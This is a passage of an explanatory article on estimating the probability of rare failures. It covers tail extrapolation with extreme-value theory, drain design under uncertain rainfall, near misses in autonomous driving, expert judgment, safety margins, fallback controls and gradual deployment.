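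The theorem gives engineers a reason to assume a particular form for the tail, and Bahadur and Savage showed that some assumption about the tail is unavoidable. But the theorem describes a limit and doesn't guarantee accuracy at any particular threshold. A standard normal disturbance exceeds 2.33 in 1 percent of draws, by 0.34 on average, and its limiting shape is 0. An engineer who extrapolated from that threshold with a shape of 0 would estimate the chance of exceeding 4 at 7.2 in 100,000, when the true figure is 3.2. The estimate for exceeding 8 would be nearly a million times too high. These errors overestimate the risk, which is the cautious direction, but for a lognormal distribution, whose limiting shape is also 0, the same method gives probabilities that are too low.

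### An estimator for small samples

Arsenault and colleagues use the theorem to estimate the tail of a system's cost when no model is available and each run is expensive. From m observed costs, they take the threshold s at roughly the 90th percentile, so that about a tenth of the costs, k of them, lie above it. They fit σ and ξ to the k excesses and calculate

VaR = s + (σ/ξ) × ((k/(mα))^ξ − 1)

CVaR = (VaR + σ − ξs)/(1 − ξ)

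The formulas apply when α is smaller than k/m and ξ is below 1. If ξ is 1 or above, the fitted tail has an infinite mean, so CVaR is infinite too.

The quantity to estimate is the *upper-semideviation*, the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean, counting only the worst fraction α of runs. The estimate provably equals α times the difference between the fitted CVaR and the sample mean.

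The estimator was tested at α = 0.01 on six distributions with known tails, two of them heavy and two bounded. For every sample size from 20 to 99, estimates from 10,000 samples were compared with a reference from more than 4 million draws. The new estimator had a smaller average error than an ordinary sample average when samples were small, but the ordinary average did better with enough data.

Part of extrapolation's advantage in these tests comes from a bias in the ordinary estimator. That estimator adds up how far the largest costs exceed the mean and divides by the number of samples. With 20 samples, even a single cost counts as 5 percent of all outcomes, although the target is the worst 1 percent. For an exponential cost with a mean of 1, the true value is 0.046, but the estimate from the largest of 20 samples averages 0.13. The bias nearly vanishes at about 90 samples, where one observation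 counts for roughly 1 percent. The tests are therefore weaker evidence for extrapolation than they appear, and they cover extrapolation only as far as a one-in-100 outcome.

Arsenault and colleagues also apply the method to the monthly volume that Canada's combined sewers released from March to June each year from 2013 to 2017. Only two of these 20 months lie above the threshold. The estimated shape parameter is 0.87, which indicates a very heavy tail. Their figures imply a CVaR of about 38 million cubic meters, compared with a monthly average of 15 million.

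With two excesses, their fitting method reduces to

ξ = 1 − (smaller excess)/(larger excess)

so a shape of 0.87 means only that one month's excess was 13 percent of the other's. If the true shape were 0, two excesses would give an estimate at least that high 23 percent of the time, and they can never give a negative one. Arsenault and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, and nobody should plan a sewer with it.

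### How much depends on the shape

Fifty excesses are far better than two, but they still leave the shape parameter uncertain. Suppose 1 percent of costs exceed a threshold and the scale parameter is 1.

| Shape ξ | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 10 | CVaR at α = 0.0001, measured from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | zero | 4.3 |
| 0 | 4.5 in 10 million | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 in 100,000 | 10.7 |
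| 0.3 | 9.8 in 100,000 | 15.6 |

Moving the shape from 0 to 0.2 makes the severe outcome 90 times as likely and nearly doubles the CVaR. When an engineer fits the scale and shape together by maximum likelihood, the usual method, the standard error of the shape is about

(1 + ξ)/√k

With 50 excesses, the standard error of the shape estimate is 0.14 if the true shape is 0 and 0.17 if it is 0.2. A system with a true shape of 0.2 would therefore give an estimate of 0 or less about one time in eight. An engineer who used that estimate would report a risk at least 90 times too low.

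It takes about 180 excesses to distinguish a shape parameter of 0.2 from one of 0 with reasonable reliability, or 18,000 runs if 1 percent of them exceed the threshold. Plain Monte Carlo would need 2.4 million runs to measure a probability of 4.1 in 100,000 to within 10 percent. Extrapolation therefore needs far fewer runs, but it relies on the tail keeping the same form beyond the data.

Lowering the threshold yields more excesses from the same runs, which reduces the standard error, but it also moves the analysis further from the limit that the theorem describes. The data can show that a fitted curve matches the observed excesses, but not how far beyond them the curve remains accurate.

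### Rainfall records and a changing climate

The answers can differ widely for a drain. In a made-up example, a town's engineer wants to know how much rain to plan for. The town has measured its rainfall for 50 years. More than 40 millimeters falls in a day about once a year on average, so the record contains about 50 excesses, the amounts above 40 millimeters. The scale of these excesses is 10 millimeters.

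| Shape ξ | Daily rain exceeded once in 100 years | Daily rain exceeded once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 77 mm | 90 mm |
| 0 | 86 mm | 109 mm |
| 0.2 | 116 mm | 189 mm |

All three shapes are plausible given a standard error of 0.15. The record has only a 5 percent chance of including a 1,000-year storm, so the engineer can't expect to learn from the data which shape is right. If the town builds drains for 109 millimeters and the shape is really 0.2, the drains will overflow about once in 77 years.

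The excesses must also be independent and come from one kind of weather. Three very wet days in a row may belong to a single storm and so count as roughly one observation. A town's worst rain may also come from a different source than its ordinary heavy rain. If thunderstorms produced 49 of the excesses and the remains of a tropical cyclone produced the other, the fitted curve describes thunderstorms. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit when training on deep low-pressure systems elsewhere did not help their weather networks predict strong tropical storms.

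Climate change violates the assumption that all the observations come from one distribution. If storms become 10 percent heavier and the shape is 0, a storm that used to come once in 100 years comes about once in 46, and a 1,000-year storm about once in 370. Using only the last 25 years of the record would make the data more relevant, but would raise the standard error of the shape from 0.15 to about 0.21. The engineer could instead fit a trend, but the estimates would then depend on that trend continuing. Arsenault and colleagues acknowledge that in their sewer data, even observations from the same month in successive years may not follow one distribution.

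Extrapolating rainfall and running it through a drainage model is usually safer than extrapolating overflow directly. Overflow can stay at zero until a pipe fills and then rise steeply, so a record of small spills may be a poor guide to large ones. The rainfall method depends on the drainage model being accurate when the pipes are full.

### Near misses

In traffic, the milder event is often a near miss. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash prediction must learn from crashes that didn't happen. The measures it lists include *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed, and *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Liu, Prato and Markkula relied on time to collision at their junctions in Leeds.

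If every crash passes through a near miss, the crash probability splits into two factors:

P(crash) = P(near miss) × P(crash, given a near miss)

The rate of near misses is easy to measure, but the fraction that become crashes is hard to estimate. If one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash, estimating that fraction to within 10 percent takes about 100 crashes, as many as plain Monte Carlo needs. Near misses reduce the number of crashes needed only if the engineer can get the fraction from another source, such as a fitted tail or an earlier system.

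Taking the fraction from an earlier system is risky because it can differ between causes. Suppose that misjudged speeds lead to 10,000 near misses and 5 crashes, while failures to detect another vehicle lead to 10 near misses and 5 crashes. An update that removes 90 percent of the misjudged speeds would cut near misses by about 90 percent but crashes by only 45 percent.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates some of the causes of collisions in 300 simulated runs of an automated truck, generated with a sampler aimed at failures. The runs included nine collisions and ten near misses, defined as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. In four of the collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. The truck's planning software caused the other five. Better planning could prevent those five, but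 near misses caused by other drivers' sudden moves would reveal little about such planning failures.

Near misses can be more useful for training a controller than for measuring its safety. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test track, describes a "seesaw problem" in which developers retrain a driving algorithm to fix one failure, and later a variation of it or an entirely new failure appears. Their instinct is to add more crash data. Liu's team also trained on near misses, which happen a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated tests and include a maneuver that avoided a crash. In the team's 2026 *Nature Communications* study, this improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent in tests at Mcity. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) had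 reported gains in simulation from a related approach, in which the surrounding vehicles learned to provoke near misses and became more aggressive during training.

The 90 percent improvement is relative, and the university doesn't give the crash rates behind it. Another Mcity study, Part II of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Autoware, a free driving program, in about 3,500 simulated episodes. Autoware crashed roughly once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Cutting that rate by 90 percent would still leave it at about 100 times the human rate. The 90 percent result is good evidence that near misses help an algorithm learn, but it doesn't establish how safe the improved vehicle is.

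Near misses and disasters are most likely to share causes when they differ only in degree, for example when slightly later braking or slightly more rain would have led to disaster. They may also share a cause when luck or a person's intervention prevented a disaster. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same MCAS fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. In Austin, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, which pointed to a fault that could injure a child. Both near misses were useful for identifying a fault, but fitting a curve to such events would have taught engineers little more.

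The number of near misses is a poor predictor of disasters whose causes differ from those of the near misses. For example, thousands of slightly low glucose readings would not help an engineer predict that a phone app would drain an insulin pump's battery.

### What specialists can add

Wang and Chapman recommend combining several kinds of knowledge. For a cancer patient, Chapman suggests combining the oncologist's expertise, the patient's recent and past data, and biological and chemical models. For hydroelectric systems, she proposes using the advice of water and energy experts along with rainfall data, weather forecasts, and models of water flow and quality. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* gives a similar example, in which data from a patient's earlier treatment cycles would help adapt the next cycle.

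These kinds of knowledge can fill each other's gaps. A model of a dam limits a forecast to what gravity and the size of the reservoir allow, and rainfall data determine the forecast's ordinary behavior. An operator may know that leaves clog one outlet every autumn, which neither the model nor the rain gauge would show. Doctors' knowledge of the TPMT enzyme filled a similar gap in the leukaemia model. Chapman also relies on a doctor to decide how few healthy cells a patient can safely have. Doctors have far more experience to draw on for this judgment about what counts as harm than they would for estimating a one-in-a-million probability.

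Combining an expert's opinion with data is mathematically easy, but the opinion can outweigh the data. Suppose a hydrologist expects the town's rainfall to have a shape parameter of 0.1 and is 95 percent sure it is between −0.1 and 0.3. When the engineer combines this opinion with the 50 excesses, it gets 69 percent of the weight, as much as about 110 excesses would, or more than a century of rain. That weight may be justified if the opinion rests on long records from similar towns. If the opinion came partly from the town's own rain gauge, the engineer has used the same data twice.

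The shortage of events also makes it hard to test how well experts judge small probabilities. Checking whether events that an expert rates at one in 10 happen that often takes about 900 judgments for an error of 10 percent. For events rated at one in 10,000, it takes about a million, more than any expert makes. The evidence therefore consists largely of individual cases, and people tend to remember those in which experts were wrong.

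The space shuttle is one of the few cases with enough trials to compare experts' estimates with the actual failure record. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. At one in 100, the chance of losing at least two is 39 percent, but at one in 100,000 it is about one in a million. Hot gas had also eroded the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but because the seals held, managers misread these near misses as evidence of a safety margin.

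This case suggests asking the people closest to the hardware and being wary of anyone who needs the estimate to be low, though it doesn't show that engineers are generally good at such estimates. Specialists are also more useful for questions whose answers an engineer can test without waiting for a disaster, such as what could cause a failure, which of two designs is more vulnerable, or why a process has a physical limit.

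### Margins and fallback actions

Designers can also make their choices depend less on the estimate, most simply by adding a margin. If the town builds drains for 189 millimeters of daily rain instead of 109, they will overflow about once in 1,000 years if the shape is 0.2, and once in 3 million years if it is 0. Even if the shape is 0.3, they will overflow only about once in 290 years, compared with once in 42 for the smaller drains. With this margin, the engineer needs to know only that the shape is unlikely to be much above 0.2.

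The margin requires nearly three-quarters more capacity, most of which the town will never use if the shape is 0. In leukaemia treatment, a margin against toxicity means a lower dose, which raises the chance of relapse. Margins also work only when the designer can tell which direction is safe, and software often has no such direction.

Caution often slows a controller down. *CP-LDS-MCTS* compared methods for driving through simulated junctions without traffic lights. In dense traffic, a controller with built-in safety constraints succeeded in 91.0 percent of runs, compared with 84.8 percent for one trained by trial and error, but its caution made it slow. A method that looked ahead and discarded unsafe moves succeeded in 94.2 percent and gave the best overall balance of safety and speed. Some of the delay attributed to caution may therefore come from a crude controller. But these success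 rates reflect common failures, and they don't show how much delay protection against a one-in-a-million crash would add.

A *fallback action* is a simple response that a controller uses when something looks wrong, such as braking or stopping a drug until the patient's blood counts recover. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* added rules that override a neural network when it makes an unsafe decision. A small network trained with these rules drove without collisions, while one trained without them crashed in every test scenario. The rules are triggered by a dangerous situation, such as following too closely, and don't require an estimate of its probability.

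A fallback can also make testing much easier. Suppose a vehicle needs its fallback once in 10,000 trips, and the fallback fails once in 100 uses. Serious failures then happen once in a million trips. By the rule of three, showing this directly with 95 percent confidence would take 3 million trips without a serious failure. Showing the two rates separately, each with 95 percent confidence, would take 30,000 trips that never need the fallback and 300 successful tests of it, which the engineer can trigger deliberately.

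The calculation assumes that the vehicle detects when it needs the fallback and that the tests resemble those moments. The fallback may also fail in the same situations as the main controller. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes a case in which a pedestrian was pinned beneath a car run by the self-driving company Cruise. A human driver would probably have stopped where they were, but the car dragged the person 20 feet to the curb. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, so hundreds of routine tests might have revealed no problem with this behavior.

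### Gradual deployment

Deploying a system gradually limits the harm from a wrong estimate and produces better evidence along the way. Suppose it has completed n trips without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage of m trips could bring up to

3m/n

failures on average. If the operator doubles the total number of trips at each stage, that is 3 failures. If the operator increases the total by only 10 percent, it is 0.3.

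Going from 1,000 trips to a billion takes 20 stages of doubling but about 145 stages of 10 percent growth. If each stage lasts a month, doubling takes less than two years and 10 percent growth takes about twelve. Delay also causes harm if the new system is safer than what it replaces. At the rates in Waymo's record, each million miles driven by a human instead of a Waymo car leads to about three more crashes with injuries.

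Independent researchers can check a record built this way. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. The Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. To make the comparison fair, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They warn that reading every description won't be practical as fleets grow, so wider deployment would need better crash reporting.

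Gradual deployment works best when failures appear quickly. If a harm takes five months to appear and the operator doubles the number of people exposed every month, that number will have grown 32-fold by the time the first cases emerge. The cancers that followed CAR-T therapy could take far longer to appear, so monitoring has to continue for years after a drug is approved. Gradual deployment also assumes that later stages resemble earlier ones, which may not be true when a fleet expands to a snowy city. A city can't build a dam in stages and learn from the first few failures, so most of the protection has to come from the safety margin.
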